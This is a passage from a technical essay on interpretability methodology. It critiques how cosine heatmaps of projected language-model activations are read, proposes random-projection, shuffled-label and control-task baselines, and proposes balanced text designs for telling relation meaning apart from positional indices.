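Cosines also change when we stretch one axis more than another, and the task a model or probe was trained on may not determine the amount of stretching. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) proves this for a simple recommender system. The system gives each user and each item a short vector and predicts the user's interest in the item from the dot product of the two vectors. Multiplying the first number in every user vector by 10 and dividing the first number in every item vector by 10 leaves all the predictions unchanged but changes the cosines between items.

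In one common form of training, all such rescalings are equally good solutions. With vectors of full length, one permitted scaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of zero. Steck and colleagues simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters, and found that reasonable choices of scaling gave very different item similarities. A second form of training, which penalises the two sets of vectors separately, fixes the scaling, but not necessarily at the values that best reflect meaning. Steck and colleagues expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems, but do not test this.

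The same argument applies to a projection fitted to indices. The regression that predicts the indices from the projected numbers can compensate for any stretching of the axes, so decoding accuracy does not determine their scale. In the two-dimensional example, Bob's neighbouring jobs had cosines of 0.89, 0 and 0.89. Stretching the entity axis by a factor of four changes these to 0.92, 0.88 and 0.92, and the two blocks almost disappear, but the projection still decodes both indices perfectly. PLS software sets the scale by a convention, which makes the result reproducible but is unrelated to semantic similarity.

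Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the problem comes from the training rather than from cosine similarity. If training requires every item vector to have length 1, stretching an axis would normally break that requirement. The proof overlooks some exceptions. For example, the four vectors (±1/√2, ±1/√2) can all keep length 1 while one axis stretches and the other shrinks, which can change a cosine from 0 to 0.5. However, such exceptions require a special arrangement of vectors, and the argument holds for ordinary data.

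Bouhsine concedes that scaling vectors to length 1 after training does not fix cosines from a model trained without that constraint. This applies to cosines of projected activations too. Steck and colleagues suggest that layer normalisation, which rescales activations inside the model, might help. But it acts on the whole activation, so it does not constrain the relative scale of the few numbers that a researcher's projection keeps.

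### What a random projection keeps

A comparison with random word pairs, such as Ethayarajh's, shows how similar arbitrary activations are in a given space. The random-projection baseline keeps the pairs and changes the space, so it shows how similar the same activations are along arbitrary directions. A well-known theorem implies that random directions largely preserve whatever pattern the activations contain.

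By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss theorem, as *Tensorized Random Projections* (2020) states it, a linear map can take m points from a high-dimensional space to k dimensions, with k of the order of ε⁻² log m, while changing every squared distance between them by at most a proportion ε. A random matrix of independent, normally distributed entries with mean zero, divided by √k, does this with high probability and does not depend on the data.

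The effect on cosines follows from a short calculation. Let u and v be two activations scaled to length 1, with cosine ρ. One row of the random matrix, a, turns them into two numbers, x = a·u and y = a·v. Leaving out the factor √k, which cancels in a cosine, both numbers are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is u·v = ρ. The k rows therefore give k independent pairs (x, y), and the projected cosine is

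r = Σxy / √(Σx² · Σy²)

This is the formula for estimating a correlation from k observations when both means are known to be zero, so projecting to four dimensions amounts to estimating a correlation from four data points.

For large k, the error r − ρ is approximately the average of xy − ρ(x² + y²)/2 over the k pairs. That expression has mean 0 and variance (1 − ρ²)², so the standard deviation of r across random matrices is about

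(1 − ρ²) / √k

Tadić, Becker and Neville (2024), in *Node Similarities under Random Projections*, prove this result for vectors that describe the nodes of a graph, and the argument is the same for activations. The formula gives the following values:

| True cosine | 4 dimensions | 100 dimensions | 400 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
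| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

The value of 0.50 is exact. The others in that column are too low because four dimensions are too few for the approximation to be accurate. At a true cosine of 0.8, an exact calculation gives a standard deviation of about 0.27 and an average of 0.75. Random projections to four dimensions therefore preserve the full-space cosines only approximately on average, shifting them slightly towards zero.

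Four dimensions are far too few for any useful guarantee about a single matrix. Tadić and colleagues also give a conservative bound on the number of dimensions needed to keep every pair of vectors within a chosen error. For twelve vectors, an error of at most 0.05 and 95 per cent confidence, the bound is about 14,700 dimensions, more than the 4,096 in the original activations.

If two activations are at right angles, a random projection to four dimensions gives them a cosine above 0.5 or below −0.5 in 39 per cent of cases. Four unrelated attributes form six pairs, so on average more than two of the six would appear strongly similar or strongly opposed. With another random matrix, different pairs would stand out. A researcher who relies on a single heatmap from a random matrix could therefore mistake noise for structure or miss real structure in the full space.

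Averaging over more texts does not remove this distortion if they are all projected with the same matrix. If the four attributes had the same activations in every text, a thousand heatmaps would be identical, and so would their average. Real activations vary because the words vary, and averaging reduces that part of the noise. But anything consistent across texts, such as the contribution of the relation, is what matters for the question about meaning, and it is projected onto the same four random directions each time and distorted in the same way.

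If uncentred activations have cosines around 0.99, about 95 per cent of random projection matrices will keep a given pair's cosine above 0.95. The heatmap will then look almost uniform, whatever pattern remains once the component the activations share is removed. After centring, the same matrices could give cosines anywhere from strongly positive to strongly negative. A heatmap from a random projection can therefore lack a clear pattern because the shared component dominates or because the projection distorts the cosines, and neither implies that the full space has no pattern.

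Noise also explains why a learned projection so easily looks better than a random one. Suppose that, after centring, one tenth of each attribute vector's squared length lies along a single direction, with Bob's current jobs on one side and his disliked jobs on the other, and that the remaining components are unrelated. The full-space cosines are then 0.1 within the groups and −0.1 between them, a gap of 0.2. A random projection to four dimensions would on average show a slightly smaller gap, with a standard deviation of about 0.43, so the groups would usually not be visible in a single heatmap. A learned projection that kept only the separating direction would show cosines of 1 within the groups and −1 between them.

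That tenth could encode either the relation's meaning or the attribute's place in Bob's list. If the heatmap is sharp under the learned projection and vague under a random one, that is good evidence that the learned projection has isolated something from the rest of the activation. But PLS is designed to isolate the indices, so the contrast adds little evidence that the subspace represents meaning.

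### A sound random-projection baseline

A fair comparison gives the learned and random projections the same input. The researcher subtracts the same mean before both projections, preferably one computed from a large separate set of attributes, and standardises the coordinates for both or for neither. Software defaults can make the inputs differ. The PLS implementation in the scikit-learn library subtracts the mean and, by default, divides each coordinate by its standard deviation before it projects new data. Multiplying the raw activations by a random matrix does neither, so only the learned projection would get the two corrections that Timkey and van Schijndel found helpful.

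The random numbers should average zero. If they all lie between 0 and 1, every row has the same positive bias, which adds the same multiple of the sum of the activation's coordinates to each projected number. That shared term can push the cosines towards 1 or −1.

Random and learned matrices can also differ in how they stretch the subspace they keep. *Lecture Notes on Randomized Linear Algebra* (2016) notes that a normally distributed random matrix is not strictly a projection, because its rows are only approximately orthogonal. With 4,096 coordinates, two rows typically have a cosine of about 1/64, and their lengths differ by only 1 or 2 per cent. The rows of a learned matrix may overlap or differ in length much more, which stretches some directions relative to others. One way to match the stretching is to factorise the learned matrix as W = UΣVᵀ, keep U and Σ, and replace the directions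 in V with random orthonormal ones. The two matrices then stretch their subspaces identically and differ only in which subspace they keep.

The next step is to replace visual comparison with a score, chosen before looking at the results. If two pairs of relations are supposed to be similar, a simple score is the average cosine within the pairs minus the average cosine between them. The researcher computes it for the learned projection and then for many random matrices, say 999, passing the same texts through each. If b of the N random scores are at least as high as the learned one, the p-value, the probability of such a high score under random directions alone, is

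(b + 1) / (N + 1)

With a single random matrix, the p-value can never fall below 1/2, however many texts the matrix processes. With 19 matrices it can reach 0.05, and with 999 it can reach 0.001. Holmström and colleagues use the same logic elsewhere in their study, comparing each correlation with its distribution over 10,000 random reshufflings of the data. The extra draws take little compute, because the researcher can store the activations once and does not have to run the language model again. For the CBR heatmaps, Dai and colleagues describe one random matrix and report no numerical score.

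Researchers should report the full-space cosines alongside these results, with the same centring and scaling, because these are the values that the random projections estimate with noise. Holmström and colleagues also recommend reporting the average cosine of random pairs and the number of principal components that hold most of the variance. Such summaries have limits. For example, *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) notes that a popular single score for anisotropy measures how uneven a space is but not in which directions. If two directions dominate the attributes, researchers should repeat the comparison after standardising the coordinates or removing those directions.

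Together, these figures distinguish three cases. If the full space already has strong groups and the learned score falls in the middle of the random distribution, the activations represent the distinction across many directions, and the learned subspace captures it no better than a random one. If the full space has only faint groups but the learned score is far above the random distribution, that would indicate that the projection has concentrated a pattern that other information obscures in the full space. If the learned score is well below the random ones, the projection discards similarity that the model represents elsewhere. We would expect this from a subspace that held only indices, in texts where similar relations were far apart in the order.

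## Texts built with a known pattern of similarity

Comparing cosines is informative only if the researcher knows in advance which attributes should lie close together. Dai and colleagues therefore built a separate set of texts in which they chose which relations have similar meanings. To judge the result, we need to know what cosines a subspace that held only ranks would produce for the same texts, and these differ greatly between the three kinds of text they used.

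### The three patterns

Each text gives a person four attributes, and the relations that introduce them fall into two groups by meaning. The name of each pattern gives the sizes of the groups in order:

| Pattern | Bob's four jobs, in shortened form |
|---|---|
| 2to2 | He works as a coach and serves as an editor. Yet he hates being a guard and dislikes being a student. |
| 1to3 | He is a coach, but the thought of being an editor frustrates him. He hates the idea of being a guard and sees no joy in being a student. |
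| 3to1 | He works as a coach and serves as an editor. He also takes on the role of a guard, but he dislikes being a student. |

Dai and colleagues analyzed these texts with the projection they had learned from the main stories, so the test patterns could not influence which directions it keeps. They reduced each attribute's activation to four numbers, computed the cosine for every pair of a person's attributes and displayed the results as a four-by-four heatmap. They repeated this with one random matrix of the same size. The test covers the job, city and country domains in both Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

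They report that the learned projection clearly reproduces the intended groups, while the random one shows a less clear structure. They conclude that the subspace "embeds semantic information", so attributes in similar relations have similar representations and therefore similar indices.

A four-by-four heatmap contains only six distinct cosines, because it is symmetric and its diagonal is always 1. The study does not report these values or state whether the activations were centred. The comparison with the random heatmap adds little, because a single random projection to four dimensions is so noisy. The argument therefore depends on the learned heatmaps and on whether anything other than meaning could produce them.

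### What a straight axis of ranks predicts

The earlier example of centring implies that a subspace holding only evenly spaced ranks would produce one block for "coach" and "editor" and another for "guard" and "student". These are the same blocks that the 2to2 texts are supposed to reveal, and they would appear even if all four relations meant the same thing.

Dai and colleagues first presented the test in March 2026, in a paper without peer review for the annual meeting of Japan's Association for Natural Language Processing. In that version, they showed a heatmap only for 2to2 texts, with no random projection for comparison, and already concluded that the subspace embeds semantic information. A subspace that encoded only rank would produce the same heatmap, so the March evidence could not support their conclusion.

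The April version adds the 1to3 and 3to1 patterns, for which the two explanations differ. The table gives the sign of each cosine under a straight axis of ranks and under a perfect representation of relation meaning:

| Pair | Ranks only, any pattern | Meaning, 2to2 | Meaning, 1to3 | Meaning, 3to1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coach–editor | + | + | − | + |
| editor–guard | − | − | + | + |
| guard–student | + | + | + | − |
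| coach–guard | − | − | − | + |
| editor–student | − | − | + | − |
| coach–student | − | − | − | − |

In the 1to3 and 3to1 texts, the ranks give the wrong sign for three of the six pairs. If the heatmaps look as Dai and colleagues describe them, a straight axis of ranks centred on its own mean cannot explain them.

The printed examples also count against an explanation based on sentences. In all three, the only full stop among the four jobs comes between "editor" and "guard", so a subspace that recorded only the sentence number would show the 2to2 blocks every time. In the 1to3 and 3to1 examples, however, that full stop falls inside a group of similar relations rather than between the two groups.

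The result for ranks depends on where the origin lies. If the subtracted mean falls between ranks 1 and 2, the centred values are, for example, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, so the first job is opposed to the other three, as in 1to3. If the mean falls between ranks 3 and 4, the result looks like 3to1. A single mean can produce only one of the three patterns. To produce them all, the activations of Bob's jobs would have to shift together between kinds of text, in the right direction each time. The overall mood of a text could conceivably cause such a shift. In the 1to3 example, Bob "too" feels frustrated, which implies that the text has already described Paul's frustration. But this shift would come from the text's content, so the subspace would no longer encode only positions.

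### Curved codes for position

Models do not always represent a quantity along a straight line. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to break a line in fixed-width text, which requires the model to track how many characters the current line already contains. Gurnee and colleagues wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150.

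The averages for each count lay along a twisting curve, with six dimensions capturing 95 per cent of their variance, even though a linear probe on an early layer predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, which would normally suggest a straight axis. The cosines between the averages were high for nearby counts, negative for counts further apart, and positive again for counts further apart still, a pattern Gurnee and colleagues call ringing.

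They attribute the ringing to a shortage of dimensions. If each count had a vector similar to its neighbours' and at right angles to all the others, the set would need many dimensions. They built such a set artificially, with the counts arranged in a circle, and the ringing appeared when they compressed it to five dimensions. Placing the counts along a straight line would either require very long vectors for high counts or leave neighbouring counts too close together to distinguish.

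Because of ringing, similarity need not fall steadily with distance. For example, if Bob's four jobs are placed on a circle in steps of 90 degrees, the cosine is 0 for neighbours, −1 for jobs two steps apart, and 0 again for "coach" and "student", which are three steps apart. A researcher who assumed that a positional code always makes distant items less similar might attribute the increase from −1 to meaning.

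With even steps around a circle, however, every pair of neighbours has the same cosine, so the heatmap shows stripes parallel to the diagonal and no blocks. Uneven steps are a greater concern. Gurnee and colleagues found that the model's features for character count respond to wider and wider ranges as the count grows, so the code distinguishes high counts less finely than low ones. If the ranks of Bob's jobs are spaced in the same way, by their logarithms, over half a circle, their angles are 0, 90, 143 and 180 degrees. "Coach" then has an average cosine of −0.60 with the other three jobs, whose average cosine with one another is 0.47. This resembles the 1to3 pattern, although the code contains only ranks.

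It is uncertain whether an ordering index would curve like this. The model has to fit 150 character counts into a small space, but only four relation types. Gurnee and colleagues found only moderate curvature late in the model for two shorter counts, the characters remaining in a line and the length of the next word. The main point for the CBR subspace is that an R² close to 1 does not establish that ranks lie on a straight line, so tests also need to rule out the predictions of a curved index.

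Comparing the same pair across patterns avoids having to assume a shape for the positional code. "Coach" and "editor" are first and second in all three kinds of text, so a code that depends only on rank, whether straight, curved or unevenly spaced, gives them the same cosine each time. Meaning predicts a high cosine in the 2to2 and 3to1 texts and a low one in the 1to3 texts. The change in a given cell from one heatmap to another is therefore the best evidence in the experiment, stronger than the blocks in any single heatmap. Five of the six pairs allow this comparison. The exception is "coach" and "student", which differ in meaning in every pattern. If the reported blocks are real, the subspace must respond to something about the facts besides their rank.

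### What else separates the groups

In the job examples, the blocks could reflect tone instead of the meaning of the relation, and the rewritten stories strengthen the difference in tone. In the 2to2 text, Bob is thriving in his first two jobs and feels constrained in the others. In all three patterns, the tone changes exactly where the meaning does, so tone alone would produce the same blocks.

Contrast words also mark the boundary: the 2to2 example has "Yet" before the disliked jobs, and the other two have "but" exactly where the meaning changes. Activations for the jobs after the contrast word could contain information about that word that activations for the earlier jobs lack. This would be enough to separate the groups, even if the activations did not represent what "hates" means.

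Distance in words is a less complete explanation. Successive jobs are 5, 11 and 5 words apart in the full 2to2 example, and 16, 8 and 11 words apart in the 1to3 example. In both, the longest gap is between the two groups. In the 3to1 example the gaps are 5, 8 and 6 words, so the longest is inside the group of similar relations. If that is typical, a code for the distance between mentions would not produce the 3to1 blocks.

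The similarity test uses two meanings, current and disliked jobs, that apparently always had the labels 1 and 4 in the main stories. If PLS learned to separate their wording, the projection would also separate the two groups in this test, wherever they came in the list. The projection would then be sensitive to meaning, but calling its relation axis an index would be misleading.

A subspace that holds only indices could also produce all three patterns. The model may treat "works as" and "serves as" as one type of relation, just as it would have to merge "adores" and "has a fondness for" in the city stories. The relations in a 2to2 text would then have the indices 1, 1, 2 and 2.

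The explanations differ in the relation index we should read for each of Bob's jobs:

| What the relation axis holds | 2to2 | 1to3 | 3to1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank in Bob's list | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Index of the relation type, with similar relations merged | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1, 2 |
| Meaning or tone, with the labels it had in the main stories | 1, 1, 4, 4 | 1, 4, 4, 4 | 1, 1, 1, 4 |

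Cosines group the attributes the same way for the second and third rows, so the heatmaps cannot distinguish between them. The projection's regression could, because it converts the projected numbers into a predicted index. A value near 2 for "guard" in a 2to2 text would favour merged types, and a value near 4 would favour the labels learned from the main stories. Putting the disliked jobs first would sharpen the contrast, because merged types would give them index 1 while the learned labels would still give them 4. Dai and colleagues report only the cosines for these texts.

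Their conclusion that similar relations have "thus similar indices" fits either row. Together, the three patterns rule out only the first row, a plain rank. The result therefore supports the modest claim that the relation axis reflects how the model has classified the relation or the passage around it. It does not show that the subspace represents degrees of similarity in meaning. Every pair in the test is either clearly similar or clearly different, so a simple tag for each of the two groups would produce the same heatmaps.

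### Orders that separate meaning from distance

All three patterns place similar relations next to each other, which gives a positional code an advantage. To measure this advantage, we can score each of the six pairs 1 if the two relations have the same meaning and 0 if they do not, then correlate the scores with the distance in rank. The table also includes two orders that Dai and colleagues did not use. A and B stand for the two meanings.

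| Order | Pairs with the same meaning | Correlation with distance | Gap from distance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AABB (2to2) | 1–2, 3–4 | −0.63 | +0.30 |
| ABBB (1to3) | 2–3, 2–4, 3–4 | −0.45 | +0.20 |
| AAAB (3to1) | 1–2, 1–3, 2–3 | −0.45 | +0.20 |
| ABAB | 1–3, 2–4 | +0.32 | −0.15 |
| ABBA | 1–4, 2–3 | +0.32 | −0.15 |

The gap is the average cosine of pairs with the same meaning minus the average cosine of the other pairs. The last column shows the gap for an invented code in which the cosine is 0.4 for neighbouring jobs, 0.1 for jobs two ranks apart and −0.2 for jobs three ranks apart, whatever the relations mean. In a 2to2 text, this code produces a gap of 0.30, which looks like a representation of meaning. In an interleaved ABAB text, the gap is negative, so a positive gap would have to arise despite the effect of distance.

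An ABAB text might read, "Bob works as a coach, used to be an editor, serves as a guard and was formerly a student." This wording also removes most of the other differences between the groups, because all four relations are neutral in tone, there is no contrast word, and everything is in one sentence. But current and previous jobs both had labels in the main stories, so a researcher could instead use relations absent from the projection's training data, such as jobs Bob is training for and jobs he has written about. If attributes in similar new relations still lie close together, the projection has not merely memorised the phrases for four familiar relations.

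Using AABB, ABAB and ABBA equally often is better than using any one of them, because each pair of ranks then shares a meaning in exactly one of the three orders, so the overall correlation between meaning and distance is zero. The researcher should also swap A and B in half of the texts, so that each meaning comes early as often as late. This gives all six arrangements of two As and two Bs.

For texts that are not balanced in this way, a regression can estimate both effects together. For attributes *i* and *j* in one person's list, the model is

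cosineᵢⱼ = β₀ + β₁ · sameᵢⱼ + β₂ · |*i* − *j*| + error

Here β₁ estimates how much a shared meaning raises the cosine between two attributes at the same distance, and β₂ estimates how much the cosine changes with each step in rank. If we add 0.4 to the cosine of every pair with the same meaning in the invented code above, the cosines in an ABAB text are 0.4 for all three pairs of neighbours, 0.5 for the two pairs at a distance of two, and −0.2 for the first and last jobs. The regression recovers both effects exactly, with β₁ = 0.4 and β₂ = −0.3. The simple gap would be only 0.25, because pairs with the same meaning are farther apart on average in this order.

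Such a regression still works despite the correlation of −0.63 in 2to2 texts, which increases the standard error of β₁ by about 30 per cent compared with a balanced design. Assuming the wrong shape for the effect of distance is more serious. For the straight axis of ranks with centred values, the cosines in a 2to2 text are +1 for the two pairs with the same meaning and −1 for the other four. The regression then gives β₁ = 2 and β₂ = 0, which would indicate an effect of meaning alone, although the axis holds only ranks. Ringing would cause a similar problem, because a single slope cannot describe a similarity that first falls and then rises with distance.

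A more robust version gives every pair of ranks its own constant and combines several orders, numbered *p*:

cosineᵢⱼₚ = αᵢⱼ + β · sameᵢⱼₚ + error

The constant αᵢⱼ absorbs the cosine that any fixed positional code, including a curved one, gives a pair of ranks. The estimate of β therefore depends only on how the cosine for the same pair of ranks changes between orders. It summarizes the earlier comparison between heatmaps as a single number. This method would already work on the three existing patterns, but it would not remove the effects of tone and contrast words. Researchers could add terms for these effects, but only if some texts vary tone and contrast words separately from meaning.

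The same regression can test for degrees of similarity. Human judges would rate how similar the relations in each pair are, and their ratings would replace the scores of 0 or 1. "Works as" and "serves as" might score high, "works as" and "volunteers as" somewhat lower, and "works as" and "hates being" very low. If the cosines also followed the intermediate scores, a tag for each type of relation would not be enough to explain them.

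The usual regression standard errors would be too small here, because the six cosines come from only four vectors and are not independent. Researchers often deal with this by shuffling the item labels and recalculating the result many times. But four attributes can be divided into two pairs in only three ways, so a single 2to2 heatmap can never give a p-value below 1/3, however clear its blocks are. For 1to3 and 3to1, there are four ways to single out one attribute, so the limit is 1/4.

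More texts with the same relations would make each cosine more precise, but the researcher would still be generalizing about relations from a handful of phrases. A better test treats each set of relations as one observation. If positive and negative values of β were equally likely, the probability that ten separate sets would all give a positive β would be about 1 in 1,000. Dai and colleagues made a start on this with three domains in the CBR study. They found the reported pattern in all three, but the corresponding probability is 1 in 8.

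### Texts that conflict with a stereotype

Another way to separate two explanations is to write texts for which they predict opposite results. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, did this for the meaning of individual words. Their texts follow the form of the earlier example about the nurse in Singapore and the CEO in Canada. The facts either match the stereotype about each occupation or contradict it, as when the CEO is female.

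The model they studied is Tulu-2-13b, which has 40 layers and 5,120 numbers in each activation. A propositional probe reads facts from such activations in two stages. First, separate linear probes detect which words are names, countries, occupations or foods. The method then matches each attribute to a name by a measure of similarity in a binding subspace, in which tokens that belong together should have similar activations. For activations *s* and *t*, the measure is

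*d*(*s*, *t*) = *s*ᵀ U S² Uᵀ *t*

The columns of U are the directions of the subspace, and the diagonal matrix S states how much weight each direction has.

Feng and colleagues found these directions without labelling any positions. They took texts about two people in two countries and moved the activations until the model's accuracy on who lived where fell to chance, 50 per cent. They then calculated which small changes to a name and a country, made together, would most increase the probability of the correct answer. The 50 most important of the 5,120 directions were enough to swap the bindings of two people. Unlike PLS, this procedure does not build a numerical order into the result, because it selects directions by their effect on binding rather than by how well they predict an index.

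Another control tested whether the similarity merely reflected sentence boundaries. One text linked each person to a country in a separate sentence, while another linked both people to their countries in parallel within a single sentence. The activations formed groups by person in both cases. The CBR similarity test has no such deliberate control, although the full stops in its printed examples serve a similar purpose.

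For a text with three people, the similarity measure did not clearly distinguish the second person from the third, even though swapping their activations within the subspace swapped their bindings. Feng and colleagues suggest that the 50 dimensions may include directions unrelated to binding, or may capture binding incompletely. A heatmap without clear groups is therefore weak evidence that a subspace lacks a distinction, and clear groups may have several causes.

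The stereotype test used 400 texts. Feng and colleagues asked the model directly for the gender of a given occupation, and compared its answer with that of a probe, which selected the gender word more similar to the occupation in the binding subspace. They swapped the last two sentences in half the texts so that neither method could succeed by matching the first occupation with the first gender. Both methods were less accurate when the facts contradicted the stereotype, but the probe's accuracy fell much less. The researchers infer that the bias affects both how the model links the facts and how it answers questions about them; reading the activations avoids only the second effect.

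Dai and colleagues used the same model and the same kind of text when they read the entity index from the gender word. Their comparison of the methods gives the following accuracies:

| Method | Facts agree with the stereotype | Facts contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question to the model | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Similarity in the binding subspace | about 0.93 | about 0.83 |
| Entity index from the CBR subspace | 0.95 | 0.94 |

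The first two rows are estimates from bar charts in the earlier paper, which does not give the numbers, so small differences are unreliable. If each condition contains 200 texts, sampling error adds about two percentage points of uncertainty to most of these values. The difference between 0.95 and 0.93 is therefore uninformative, but the difference between 0.94 and 0.83 is too large to dismiss on these grounds.

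Dai and colleagues, though, fitted the CBR projection with index labels on texts with the same template as the test but different words. Feng and colleagues derived their subspace from simple statements about names and countries, then applied it to a new kind of text with occupations and genders. Part of the CBR method's advantage may come from fitting on the test's template. A fairer comparison would fit both methods on the same texts, or test the CBR projection on a template not used to fit it.

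The result is still useful evidence about the entity index. The word "female" has no fixed connection to the second person in a text, and if the CBR test kept the swapped sentences, as its shared settings imply, the order of the gender sentences does not give the answer either. To give the CEO index 2, the model has to connect "female" with Canada and Canada with the CEO. The index the probe reads is positional, but the model can assign it correctly only by using the relations stated in the text. The same would apply to the merged relation types in the similarity test.

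These texts leave the meaning of relations untested. In the data that Feng and colleagues used to develop their probes, each kind of attribute goes with only one relation. A country is always where someone lives, and an occupation is always what someone works as, so the probe can identify the relation from the type of word. This would not work for Bob, whose four attributes are all jobs. Identifying the job he actually holds would require either a representation of the relation's meaning or an index that the reader can look up in the text.

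## Baselines beyond random projection

Even with better texts, a heatmap needs a baseline for comparison. The random matrix in the CBR similarity test is a weak baseline because it is unrelated to the indices and also ignores which directions vary most. Either difference could make the learned heatmap look sharper. A stronger baseline changes only one property and keeps the rest. The last row of the table is a positive control, a comparison in which the test should succeed.

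| Comparison | What stays the same | What changes | False conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection fitted to shuffled indices | Activations, fitting method, number of components | The link between attributes and indices | The blocks appear because the fit found the indices |
| Principal components with matched variance | Activations, number of dimensions, share of variance kept | The choice of directions | The blocks are specific to the CBR subspace |
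| Nonsense categories | Model, analysis, size and order of the groups | Whether the members of a group share a meaning | The blocks reflect meaning |
| Untrained weights | Architecture, texts, analysis | Everything the model learned in training | The blocks come from learned computation |
| Projection chosen for meaning | Texts, similarity measure | What the projection is designed to keep | A missing pattern means that the model does not represent meaning |

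### Shuffled indices and matched variance

PLS favours high-variance directions even when the labels are random. With a single label y, its first direction is proportional to Hᵀy. Shuffling y makes this vector random, but its expected squared length along each principal component is still proportional to that component's variance. If the first component holds 30 per cent of the variance, a direction from a shuffled fit has about 30 per cent of its squared length there, compared with about 1/4,096 for an ordinary random direction. A shuffled fit is therefore a random projection with the same bias toward high-variance directions as the real fit. If it also produces blocks, that bias is enough to explain them.

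The shuffling method determines what the baseline tests. Shuffling the labels across all stories breaks every link. Shuffling the four relation indices separately within each person's list leaves the entity index intact and isolates the relation axis. Using the same scrambled labels in every story, such as 3, 1, 4, 2, removes only the order of the relation types. If the blocks remain after this last change, they do not depend on the ranks.

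Variance matching makes a similar comparison without labels. A random projection to four dimensions keeps on average about 0.1 per cent of the variance in a 4,096-dimensional activation, while the four leading principal components keep as much as any four directions can. A learned projection lies somewhere in between. The researcher can match its variance by drawing random four-dimensional subspaces from within the leading components. For example, if the learned subspace keeps 10 per cent of the variance and the first 36 components hold 90 per cent, random subspaces within those 36 keep on average 4/36 of 90 per cent, which is also 10 per cent. If the random subspaces show the same blocks as the learned one, the grouping of relations is a major source of variation in the activations. The model might still represent meaning, but the CBR subspace would have no special role in representing it.

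Zhou provides an example of how much a more demanding baseline can add. He averaged the change in a model's activation when a question switches from one fact in a list to another. He then added this average to a question about a new list of four facts and checked whether the model answered with the fact at the corresponding place. He also computed the same kind of vector from prompts that lacked the facts, and scaled all the vectors to one length. The success rates, in per cent, were:

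| Source of the vector | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts with the facts | 71.3 | 41.7 | 10.3 |
| Names listed in the same order, no facts | 2.5 | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| Names listed in shuffled order, no facts | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Question alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Random direction | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The margin over the ordered list of names is less than threefold in Llama but nearly thirtyfold in Qwen. Comparing only with random directions hides this difference, because almost any arbitrary direction fails and the result therefore looks equally secure in all three models.

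### Control tasks

Researchers have used random labels for years to check probes. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, argued that a probe's score depends on the probe as well as on the activations, since a flexible probe can learn a task largely by itself. Their control tasks pair the same inputs with random outputs. For parts of speech, every distinct word receives a random tag and keeps it wherever it occurs, so "coach" might count as a preposition throughout. The probe then has to memorise the tags. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the resulting measure in its usual form:

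selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for part-of-speech tagging were more selective than multilayer networks of similar accuracy, which is a reason to prefer simple methods such as PLS.

Selectivity assumes that the activations cannot help with random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes this. Its probe, which prompts the language model, scored 74.48 per cent on a control task for parts of speech, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another of the study's tests ranked it as the most selective. The paper argues that activations can still carry information useful for the control task even when the labels are random. For example, if activations clearly distinguish words, any fixed assignment of tags to words becomes easier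 to learn.

A control task that gave each relation type a fixed random number would have the same problem. A linear probe can fit any numbers to four distinct tags, so low selectivity would not imply that the probe is too flexible.

For labels that are numbers, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), a study of geographical knowledge, shuffles the targets ten times and reports

probe error reduction = 1 − (error on the real task / average error on the shuffled tasks)

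With squared errors, a relation-index probe with an R² of 0.95 scores 0.95 on this measure if the shuffled fits do no better than predicting the mean. The probe scores 0.92 if the shuffled fits reach an R² of 0.34, the rough upper limit for fits to random indices in the CBR study. The correction is small because the probe's fit is nearly perfect.

More recently, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts control tasks to position. It trains probes to predict whether inserting an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will recover the correct answer. Earlier positions in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recognising the position. Another shuffles the true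 labels among activations at the same position. Scores measure how reliably a probe ranks successes above failures, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. The probes outscored the second control by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, and the difference was positive for all 50 probes, so they detect something besides position.

This second control suits the CBR question well. A researcher could train a probe on the four projected numbers to tell current from disliked jobs, then shuffle those labels only among jobs at the same position in the list. With the existing texts, this is possible only for the second and third jobs, because the first job is current and the last is disliked in all three patterns.

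### Nonsense categories: a dispute about hierarchies

Shuffled labels test a fitted projection. A different risk is that an analysis produces an attractive geometry for any set of categories, meaningful or not. A dispute over this risk began with *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024).

They studied unembedding vectors. A language model has one such vector γ(y) for each token y in its vocabulary, and it scores the token as a possible continuation by taking the dot product of γ(y) with its final activation. Park and colleagues first transformed the vectors so that the vocabulary as a whole varies equally in every direction:

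g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ])

They then estimated a vector ℓ for each concept from the words that belong to it. Their main claim is that moving from a general concept to a more specific one is a step at right angles to the general concept:

ℓ(animal) · (ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(animal)) = 0

They also claimed that sets of categories such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish form a simplex (a triangle, tetrahedron or higher-dimensional equivalent). They tested these claims on Google's Gemma model with 957 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns by kind.

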